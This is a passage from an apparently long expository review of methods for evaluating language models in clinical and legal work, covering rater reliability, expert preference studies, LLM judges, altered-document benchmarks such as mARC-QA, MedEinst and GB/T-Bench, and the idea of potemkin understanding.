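The question asked may affect people as well. In another session, one of the two clinicians looked at ten omissions that the models had rejected and judged eight of them. This time the clinician was asked whether the models had been wrong to reject them, and thought none of the eight rejections was wrong. The items were also different, so the change of question may not explain the result.

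### The scale

Many studies of clinical notes use the PDQI-9, a scale for rating a note's quality. Fox and colleagues cite Walker and colleagues (2017), who had 220 emergency department notes rated twice on this scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.07, so one set accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in the other, and a single rating depended far more on the rater than on the note.

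The scale is still in use. Reddy and colleagues (2026), also cited in the audit, compared eleven scribe products with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty blinded raters used a modified PDQI-9 and scored the human notes higher in every category. Having many raters helps, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of n ratings is when any two raters correlate at r:

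reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If all thirty rated every note and agreed no better than Walker's raters, the result would be:

(30 × 0.07) / (1 + 29 × 0.07) = 2.1 / 3.03 = 0.69

That is respectable for an average of ratings that are nearly worthless individually. But averaging removes only the errors that raters make independently. If most clinicians rate a tidy note as more accurate than it is, averaging thirty of their ratings will not remove that error. The four models that read debt covenants also shared errors, missing the same limits. The AI notes lost in the study by Reddy and colleagues, so any shared preference for polished text was not strong enough to put them ahead.

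A scale with fewer points may make raters more consistent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, reports that finer sets of labels lower agreement. In medicine, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that relabelled ContractNLI, found that agreement between evaluators of scribes changed when the researchers converted five-point ratings to three-point ones. Some of the benefit of a coarser scale is due to chance, since two people choosing at random agree 20% of the time on five points and 33% on three.

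### The answer key

Instead of asking for a rating, researchers can compare a model's note with one that a clinician wrote about the same consultation, but this works only if the clinician's note is right. For their study of omissions, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the transcripts. Models helped with the checking and were instructed not to penalise fair paraphrases.

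All 98 notes differed materially from their transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In PriMock57, more than half of all discrepancies, minor ones included, were missing facts. Some others turned a tentative remark into a firm one. In one consultation, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

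An answer key like this can reward form directly. A model's note will resemble the reference if it leaves out what clinicians usually leave out and states guesses as diagnoses, but the model will lose points for adding something if it records the missing fact.

The error counts are probably too high. The models graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in PriMock57 as critical to treatment or safety. That is 6.5 per note, which is hard to believe of ordinary notes by practising clinicians. Fox and colleagues say that their standard is stricter than what adequate documentation requires, and the experiment with the two instructions shows how much such a count can vary. We can safely conclude that these reference notes are incomplete records, but the average number of errors depends heavily on who is counting and how.

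### Sixteen law professors

Asking experts which of two answers they prefer requires neither a rating scale nor an answer key. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, did this with sixteen contract law professors from fourteen US law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could also consult the course textbook.

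The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and every professor chose the models' answers more often than not. They marked 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' as harmful to learning. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

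One reading is that the models gave better answers. The harmful marks support this, because they record damage to the student rather than which answer reads better. The results on hypothetical questions support it too. Gemini won 74% of those comparisons, close to the 77% it won on questions about what a case or statute says. Some of the hypotheticals change a fact in a well-known case. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a seller who privately meant the sale of a farm as a joke was still bound, because the buyer had taken it seriously. In one question, the buyer overhears the seller whispering that it is a joke. A model that recited the famous result would probably get this wrong, and a contracts professor would probably notice.

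The professors may instead have rewarded polish. They had been told to consider clarity and usefulness for teaching as well as legal accuracy, and to go with their overall judgment, so a well-phrased answer could properly win. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the models' answers to the human ones in length and structure. The match was approximate, because the prompts gave a target of 50 to 108 words based on sample answers that the professors had written earlier. Length still varied, and it was the strongest predictor of which answer won. In the researchers' statistical model, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, but similar in other surface features, would win about 65% of the time.

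The other surface features support the second reading less. Confident tone and clear structure made no measurable difference, and answers that scored as easier to read won less often. The models also won more often than all these features together predicted. But the researchers measured these features by counting words and sentence patterns, which would miss much of what makes an explanation feel fluent.

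Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than the models' win rate required. The benchmark they used is the lowest agreement that is arithmetically possible, which is lower than what chance would produce. Two professors who each independently chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time would agree this often:

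0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635

The professors agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and on questions of doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the figure for policy is clearly above chance. The professors also picked a colleague's answer more often when other professors had rated it highly, which is further evidence that they shared some standard, but that standard could include a taste for smooth prose.

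The professors' answers were also not their best work, because the instructions asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research. This is realistic for a busy teacher, but it means that the models beat quick answers, not considered ones. The first reading probably explains much of the result, given the harmful marks and the hypotheticals, but it is hard to say how much because nobody scored the answers for correctness. The researchers could have made an answer key for the 24 of the 40 questions that the professors had labelled as having a clear answer.

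Salinas and colleagues used an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, to extend the comparison to newer models. The judge agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked every model above the professors on average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. A judge chosen because it agrees with experts will also share any bias common to those experts, so this ranking doesn't help us decide between the two readings.

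### What headache specialists look for

Experts did better when they had more time. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a 200-to-300-word summary, with references, of the research on one clinical question. Systems built on Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using the abstracts of published papers. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who or what had written them.

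The specialists gave the human summaries and Sonnet's similar scores. The averages were 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10 for correctness and 9.52 each for conciseness, and the gap in completeness (8.86 against 8.40) could be due to chance. Yet when they had to pick a favourite from the four summaries, they chose the human one 26 times out of 50. The scoring method may explain this. Reviewers took off one point for each flaw, whether it was a misinterpreted study or a repeated sentence, and most summaries had so few flaws that they ended up with almost the same score.

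The specialists commented that, beyond the scored criteria, they wanted good references, practical details such as the dose of a drug, a synthesis of several studies instead of a list, and some sense of clinical experience. A dose is a good example of function because a doctor can act on it, and a summary can look complete without one.

The reviewers also used surface clues. When asked which summary a person had written, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Their comments most often mentioned the summary's focus, completeness and quality of references. In four comments, reviewers took typing or grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author. Only reviewers who guessed correctly mentioned correctness or synthesis, each in just three comments.

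The same questionnaire asked for a favourite and for a guess about authorship, so some specialists may have preferred a summary because they thought a colleague had written it. Even so, the contrast with the law professors is striking. One possible explanation is the specialists' extra effort, since they had sources and time to write while the professors had three minutes. But the subjects and models also differed, and the systems in the headache study are now well out of date.

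### Design choices with measured support

Most of the measured benefits are gains in agreement, and raters can agree and all be wrong. JudgmentBench, which *SoK* describes, is an exception because its developers knew the right order of the answers in advance. For 30 legal tasks, they prompted a model to write answers at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers who compared the answers in pairs put the levels in almost exactly the right order. Lawyers who scored each answer against a rubric, or list of marking criteria, barely recovered the order and agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-5.4 also came closer to the lawyers' order when it compared answers in pairs.

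This supports comparing documents in pairs, but not for every purpose. In JudgmentBench, a better answer was better in every respect, but two real answers may each cover an issue the other misses, which a rubric is designed to catch. On US law exams, an LLM judge that used a rubric to compare answers in pairs did only as well as one that used it to score them singly. LLM judges that compare pairs also tend to favour longer answers and to be influenced by which answer comes first. Randomising the order, as Salinas and colleagues did, deals with the influence of order, but their attempt to match lengths shows that the preference for longer answers is harder to remove.

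Some evidence also suggests that giving the rater more relevant context helps. In the study of patient messages, the judge assigned the same full set of detailed error labels as the physician for 50 of the 100 drafts when it saw past replies, and for 33 when it did not. With past replies, it found 58% of the errors the physician had labelled, up from 29%, and its precision rose from 23% to 44%. On a larger set of messages, the judge with past replies more often flagged drafts as too short or lacking empathy, so it may be picking up a clinic's habits as well as its medicine.

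Written definitions seem to help raters grade how serious an error is, as they did for the models that graded omissions, although the trials with and without definitions used different models and different items. Clinicians who later graded 32 of the scribes' errors by the same definitions matched the models' grades on 25, or 78%. But the models had graded 77% of all the scribes' errors as critical, so a clinician who called everything critical would have done about as well. In a smaller but more convincing test, Fox and colleagues picked 20 missing facts that covered all three grades, including eight on which the models had disagreed. A physician matched the official grade on 14 of the 20 and was never more than one grade away.

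More detail is not always better, however. According to *SoK*, agreement fell when language models expanded rubrics that people had written.

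## Altered documents as a test of comprehension

Experts who rate an answer may reward it for reading well. Testing a model on an altered document removes much of that risk, because the person who alters the document determines the correct answer in advance. For example, changing "Indemnified" to "Indemnifying" in the Supplier's indemnity reverses who pays when a technician is careless, so a model's answer is right or wrong however well it reads.

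### Building a set and scoring it

A full test of this kind has five steps:

1. An expert picks a passage in a real document and writes a question about its effect.
2. The expert makes two altered copies, one with an effect-changing edit and one with an effect-preserving edit.
3. A second expert answers the question for all three versions without knowing which is which. If the experts disagree, they discard the set.
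4. The model answers the same question about each version in a separate conversation, so that it cannot compare them.
5. The model earns credit only if all three answers are right.

For the indemnity, the question might be, "If the Supplier's technician carelessly causes a $100,000 claim, does the indemnity leave the Customer to pay it?" The answer is no for the original and the harmless rewording, and yes for the altered clause.

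Suppose researchers build 100 such sets from 100 contracts, and "yes" always means that a usual protection is missing. One reader always gives the template answer, "no". Another flags every contract by answering "yes". A third reads the text but makes some mistakes, and gets 70 of the 100 contracts right in each version.

| Reader | Originals right | Harmless rewordings right | Altered clauses right | Average accuracy | Sets fully right |
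|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the template answer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33% | 0 |
| Reads the text, with slips | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70% | about 34 |

The template reader scores only three points lower on average accuracy than the text reader but gets no sets right. The figure of 34 assumes that the slips are independent (0.7³ = 0.343). If the same 30 contracts caused all the slips, the figure would be 70.

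Balanced accuracy would also give the first two readers low scores, at 50% each. But it would overrate a reader who answers "yes" whenever the wording looks unfamiliar. That reader gets the originals and the altered clauses right but all the harmless rewordings wrong. This means half of the "no" answers and all of the "yes" answers are right, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. That score is higher than the 70% of the reader who follows the text, even though this reader, like the first two, gets no sets right.

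A reader who tossed a coin would get about 12 or 13 sets right, so a score of 34 is less impressive than it would be if guessing earned nothing. It is also uncertain. The sample size is 100, not 300, because three answers about the same contract are not independent. The 95% interval is roughly:

0.34 ± 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.34 ± 0.09

A test of this size can distinguish a score of 34 from coin tossing, but not from a rival's score of 40. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 345 sets. Each of the following studies uses only part of this design.

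### Medical questions where the familiar answer is wrong

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. They target the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops someone from seeing that the present problem is different. In one question, a patient with no brain takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain. Another question involves a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed rechecking it and claimed that special cuffs could take the measurement on the forehead.

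Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. All the models in the study date from around the end of 2024 or earlier. Each model answered every question 15 times, with an effect-preserving edit that changed the patient's age by up to ten days. The leading models gave consistent answers much more often than correct ones.

But the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. A model might miss the question about the missing brain because it followed a habit, or because it would have got a normal version wrong too. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by including only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

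On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly, so the answer key may also contain errors. DeepSeek-R1 consistently got nine of those 20 right and eight wrong. The researchers argue that flawed questions would have made the model's answers inconsistent, but an error in the key could also cause consistent, correct answers to be marked wrong. They inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaw, though they had written the questions themselves.

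### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They left the patient descriptions unchanged. A clinician checked every question, leaving 68 in which the new option was correct.

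All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop. Because there were only 68 questions, the interval around DeepSeek-R1's nine-point drop is wide, from about 3 to 19 points.

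The study does not report how often a model got both versions right, but the totals give a range. DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 original questions and 57 of the altered ones correctly, so it got both right in at least 52 pairs (63 + 57 − 68) and at most 57, or 76% to 84%. The same calculation gives 24% to 43% for Llama.

A model that first worked out the right treatment should have noticed that the list no longer included it. The scores of the two models trained to reason at length fell least, which fits this explanation. The others may have picked the best option still available. No doctors answered the altered questions, so we don't know whether doctors would have lost fewer points.

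The test also lacks a control in which "None of the other answers" replaces a wrong option and the right one stays on the list. Without such questions, a model that chose "none" whenever it appeared would score 100% on the altered half.

There is less evidence about newer models. The best scored about 96% on ordinary MedQA in April 2026, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), which leaves little room for improvement. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* reports that 46 models averaged 35.7% on M-ARC, which appears to be the same set of questions as mARC-QA. Many of the 46 were small, so the average is a poor guide to the best models. Grok 4's score on M-ARC changed by 11 points when the answer options were shuffled, but by only 2 points when their order stayed the same. Shuffling changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 by 5 points each. Sophont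 also found that more reasoning improved OpenAI's open models on nearly every benchmark, but not on one that resembles the test with the missing option.

### Changing the patient's symptoms

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, came closer to the full design with 5,383 pairs of cases. They began with patient records in which the correct diagnosis was barely more likely than a rival one. A model turned each record into a first-person account, and then swapped the findings that supported the correct diagnosis for findings that supported the rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. From the published scores for GPT-5, 100 pairs would divide like this:

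| GPT-5's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wrong about the original | 46 |
| Right about the original, but gave the same diagnosis after the edit | 28 |
| Right about the original, then gave some third diagnosis | 10 |
| Right about both | 16 |

GPT-5's score falls from 54% on the originals to 16% on the pairs, the highest of any model that answered without a special reasoning system. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models develop stronger expectations and so overlook contrary evidence. The scores are also consistent with guessing. The original cases were close calls, and a reader who narrowed each one to the two likely diagnoses and picked one at random would repeat the original diagnosis half the time. GPT-5 repeated it in 52% of the pairs where it had got the original right. Rewording each case without changing the diagnosis would have helped to distinguish the two explanations,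 because a model with strong expectations would repeat its answer, while one that was guessing often would not.

GPT-5 was also one of three models that voted on which pairs to keep, and every pair had at least two votes confirming that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Confirming a proposed diagnosis may be easier for models than reaching it themselves, just as the judges of clinical notes did better when they had a specific fact to look for. A more structured procedure helped here too. Qwen3-32B had to mark each finding as present, absent or not mentioned, and then look for evidence that would separate the candidate diagnoses. Its score on the pairs rose from 12% to 20%, and to 24% when it could also draw on solved cases.

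### Do LLM judges notice the change that matters?

Researchers can test an LLM judge in the same way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether seven models could recognize when scientific claims went further than their evidence. For example, if a claim said that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an effect-changing edit might extend it to all basins or say that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The effect-preserving edits changed the formatting, formality or order of the clauses. Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited decided which edits changed what was claimed.

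The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56% of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%.

Chen and colleagues are right to report the two figures separately, because an average would hide how rarely the seven judges changed their verdicts when they should have. They would average 63%. A judge could average 50% without reading the claim, either by never changing its verdict (100% and 0%) or by changing it after every edit (0% and 100%).

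The language models used as judges detected the change 38% of the time when an edit made a claim broader and 26% of the time when it made a claim more certain. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. In a clinical note, the same edit would turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. A hospital that used such a model to compare notes would probably miss many of these errors.

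The judges were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones might do better. Some may also have detected a change without shifting their score enough to alter the verdict. On the other hand, the measure counts any changed verdict as a success, while set scoring would also require each verdict to be right. The abstract also mentions a finding on the effect of prompting a model to be accurate, but the paper later lists that experiment as not done.

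### Planted errors in national standards

In the simplest test in CLAUSE, a model could earn credit by answering "yes" even if it had found nothing. GB/T-Bench, introduced by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, requires a reviewer to give the right section, category and type for each error, choosing from 25 types. The benchmark contains 488 Chinese national standards, which set technical requirements for products and industries. The researchers planted 7,306 errors in them, about 15 per document, using fixed rules for formatting errors and language models for errors of meaning.

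Two experts and three trained graduate students found 83% of the errors in a separate sample. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best single model, found 52%. Its scores are all consistent with a run on only 46 of the 488 documents, so they may be less precise than the benchmark's size suggests.

| Category | Example of an error | Found by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The text regulates a product that the scope section does not mention | 76% |
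| Structure | A heading has the wrong style of number | 76% |
| Strength of wording | "Should" appears where the standard needs "shall" | 42% |
| References | The text relies on another standard that the reference list omits | 34% |
| Terminology | A term has a different meaning from its definition | 23% |

The model did well on the standard's visible organisation and worse on single words that determine whether a manufacturer must do something or is only advised to. We would expect this pattern from form-matching, but the error categories don't cleanly separate form from comprehension. Finding an omitted reference takes careful cross-checking more than comprehension. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found only 27% of all errors but 60% of the reference errors, more than any other model.

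Strict scoring can also reject a correct finding. A safety requirement that wrongly uses "should" fits two of the error types, one for using "should" instead of "shall" and one for wording that doesn't match the clause's content. A model that found the error but chose the other label would get no credit. Experts and students who knew the categories agreed on the labels for 96% of the errors, so overlap between categories probably explains only part of the gap.

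The bigger weakness is that every document contains errors and false alarms cost very little. The benchmark's overall score deducts 0.15 × F / (F + 100), where F is the number of false flags, from the credit for errors found. The average document has 133 sections. A program that reported all 25 error types in every section would raise about 3,330 flags, of which 15 would be right:

1 − 0.15 × 3,315 / 3,415 = 0.85

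The human reviewers scored 0.66. The best AI system, which divided the review among specialised copies of GPT-5.5, scored 0.51. So a program that flags everything would easily outscore both. The test should have included some unaltered documents and penalised each error reported in them.

### What can spoil an altered document

An edit may leave traces that let a program find the right answer without processing the meaning of the text. Chen and colleagues looked for such traces in four public collections of paired answers that researchers use to check LLM judges. Using only surface features such as length and punctuation, a simple program picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. The makers of RewardBench, one of the collections, tried to stop judges from succeeding by favouring longer answers. As a result, a program that always picked the shorter answer would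 be right 60% of the time.

If a language model wrote the new clause in an altered contract, the clause's style may differ from the rest, and a reviewing model could detect the change without understanding it. Having the same person or model make both the harmless edit and the one that changes the contract's effect reduces this risk, because both versions then contain traces of editing. Researchers can also train a simple program to identify the version with the changed effect from surface features alone. If it succeeds, they should redo the edits.

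The altered document may also be too strange to represent normal work. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet the situations in mARC-QA. A model may fail on a patient without a brain and still read ordinary notes well, or it may pass because it recognised a trick question. Researchers testing models on contracts can avoid this problem by using unusual clauses that real parties negotiated, such as Arbel and Hoffman's 22 off-default clauses.

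The effect of an edit is sometimes unclear. About a third of the questions Bedi and colleagues altered did not make it into the final test. Arbel and Hoffman's reversed contracts also lacked a reliable answer key.

Harmless edits can be harder to write than harmful ones. In the study of judges, the annotators confirmed 246 of 288 edits meant to change a claim, but only 96 of 190 meant to preserve it. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. The annotators also disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes the claim. In one batch of 46 edits, one annotator thought 32 changed it, while the other two thought almost none did. Lawyers would probably disagree in a similar way about whether rewording an indemnity is harmless.

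Exposure in training can distort the results in either direction. MedQA has been public for years, and a model that had memorised the correct option might answer wrongly when that option was removed, even if it reads new cases carefully. A model that had trained on the altered questions would score higher than its comprehension warranted. Mercor, a company that sells tests and data to AI developers, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on a public medical benchmark and 64.7% on the company's own extension of it. Prior exposure could explain the gap, but so could harder questions. A later benchmark, MedEvalArena, which several mARC-QA researchers helped to build, can be regenerated with new questions when the old ones become too familiar (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026, in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

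### Spotting planted problems and reviewing contracts

Even a sound test may measure only a small part of a reviewer's job. *XLaw-JP-27B* used 26 kinds of planted problem, such as unlimited liability for one side or a right to cut prices unilaterally. The model reviewed the altered clauses with private notes on what it should find, and was then trained on the 373 reviews that covered every required point. This training did not help with expert checklists.

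They then tested it on 93 clauses from government model contracts, using checklists drawn from the commentary of the lawyer-supervised committees that wrote the contracts. The base model covered 24.0% of the points before the training and 24.2% afterwards. A second attempt, with 34 kinds of problem and 557 reviews, left the score at 24.0%.

One clause in a trademark licence shows what the trained model may not have learned from the planted problems. The clause requires the licensee to try to comply with trademark law and to get consent before using similar marks. According to the commentary, it is there because anybody can apply to have the owner's registration cancelled if the licensee misuses the mark. The trained model wrote a fluent review that mentioned missing royalties and an unclear scope but not this risk, which Claude Opus 5.5 did mention. Nobody had altered the clause, so the reviewer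 couldn't find the risk by detecting an edit and had to know why the clause was there.

The developers do not report how well the trained model spots planted problems in new clauses, which weakens the result as evidence. The training may have failed to teach even that skill, in which case there was nothing to carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 also condensed the commentary into the checklists and graded the answers, including its own. The indemnity example doesn't depend on the grading, since a model could answer every question about the altered clause correctly and still not tell the Customer that the $200,000 cap is too low for the work the Supplier is doing.

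## What passing a test shows about understanding

If a model answers correctly about every version of the Supplier's indemnity, and about a hundred similar contracts, it has functional understanding on those contracts, because its answers follow their operative effect. This doesn't settle whether it grasps what an indemnity is, as a lawyer does, and some scholars believe no test score could.

### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

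The best-known argument that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Their first premise is that a model's training data contain only form, the marks on the page. The second is that meaning is a relation between those marks and something outside language, such as the idea a speaker wants to convey. They argue that a learner who sees only one side of this relation cannot work out the other.

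"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to argue that a system can learn the form of language without learning its meaning. An octopus that knows no language taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

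One reply is to reject the second premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and text records many of those relations. This reply fits legal terms well. Nobody can point at gross negligence, and lawyers learn the term mostly by reading how it differs from ordinary negligence and what legal consequences each has.

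Another reply is that text carries information about the world, because people mostly write what they believe. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved that this information is enough to recover meaning in some simple formal languages, but not in general when an expression's meaning depends on its context. The premise that models learn only from text has also become less true, since developers now also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

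Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that judges who ask ChatGPT what a statute means are making a category error, because "syntax cannot generate semantics", and that a more reliable model would not help. If this is right, a model could pass every test and still understand nothing. But then the argument gives us no way to predict whether the model will misread the next contract.

### Why a few questions are enough for a person

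*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts with exams. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, and we trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

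To make this precise, let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, whether right or wrong. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that singles out the people who have understood:

If f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

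A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of the concept correctly but still misunderstands it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades. Passing the test guarantees understanding only for test-takers who interpret the concept in ways a person might. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, passing doesn't show that it has understood.

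Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met given constraints, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. The table shows how often they failed at these tasks after giving a correct definition.

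| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The seven models, all now obsolete, got 27.5% of the classifications wrong overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The published overall rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rates so that guessing would score 1.

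### The same test for a contract term

Nobody seems to have run this test on contract concepts, but it is easy to design one. In the rapper's contract, the agency keeps its commission if the show is cancelled, unless its own gross negligence was the cause. This is a gross negligence carve-out, and a model that understands it should be able to do all of the following:

| Task | Question | Right answer |
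|---|---|---|
| Define | What is a gross negligence carve-out? | An exception for conduct far more careless than ordinary negligence |
| Classify | A clerk at the agency mistypes the date and the show falls through. Does the agency lose its commission? | No |
| Classify | The agency ignores repeated warnings that the stage is about to collapse, and the venue cancels. Does it lose its commission? | Almost certainly |
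| Generate | Add a gross negligence carve-out to the Supplier's $200,000 cap. | "except for loss caused by the Supplier's gross negligence" |
| Edit | Change the rapper's contract so that any careless mistake costs the agency its commission. | Delete "gross" |

A model with potemkin understanding would define gross negligence correctly and then take away a commission because of a mistyped date. The examples need to be clear-cut, because courts differ on where gross negligence begins.

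Arbel and Hoffman came close to testing this concept. They then asked readers who had correctly predicted that the agency would get its full commission when the agency would lose that commission. The right option was serious misconduct or extreme carelessness, and the wrong ones included any fault at all. Most people found this hard, while the models did well. But the question was about what the hidden clause said, so it did not show whether the models could tell a mistyped date from a dangerous stage.

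### Slips and misunderstandings

The biggest weakness of the potemkin measure is that no people took the test. The argument depends on how people behave, and the researchers support it with examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. Some people can recite a definition without being able to apply it, which is one reason law exams include hypothetical cases.

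The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that passed it were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

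The formal definition also doesn't allow for slips. One wrong answer makes f different from f\*, yet a tired lawyer who misclassifies one clause in fifty still understands the concept. To investigate the failures, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, which suggests that it had no settled interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time, though it had failed at 52% of the edits, so incoherence does not explain its errors.

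### Newer models and grid puzzles

The closest study to a repeat on newer models uses puzzles instead of verbal concepts. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on 400 puzzles from the ARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

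The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Beger and colleagues then added five tasks for each rule: write it as a program, classify examples, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. The models passed all five for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since one that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five 44% of the time.

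The results don't show the earlier pattern of good definitions and poor use. Writing the rule as a program was among the hardest tasks, perhaps because a working program is much harder to write than a definition in words. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time, which Beger and colleagues see as direct evidence of a "Potemkin-like failure mode". But a correct program ought to disagree with a wrong answer, so a low figure was almost inevitable. It would be more useful to know how often a model made mistakes after writing a correct program.

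Another of their experiments suggests that many of the failures were slips. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without the example-creation task, where results were noisier, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Varying the task therefore exposed only slightly more failures than repeating it. On 15 of the 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten new rounds of testing, so a single pass is weak evidence of mastery.

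A good definition may be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. No model caught the problem in 69 of the definitions, and 62 of those were missing a piece of information. One described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. Some models raised a possible problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. A model that did the same with contracts might accept a definition of a gross negligence carve-out that was missing the word "gross".

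### Is there a right answer to test against?

All of these tests need an answer key, and some legal scholars deny that one exists for the meaning of a legal text. The dispute grew out of proposals that judges use language models. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) put that question to GPT-3.5 a thousand times each in formal and casual English. The answers to the formal version were 12.4% "yes" and 7.8% "no", and those to the casual version were 6.6% "yes" and 42.4% "no". The rest were "maybe".

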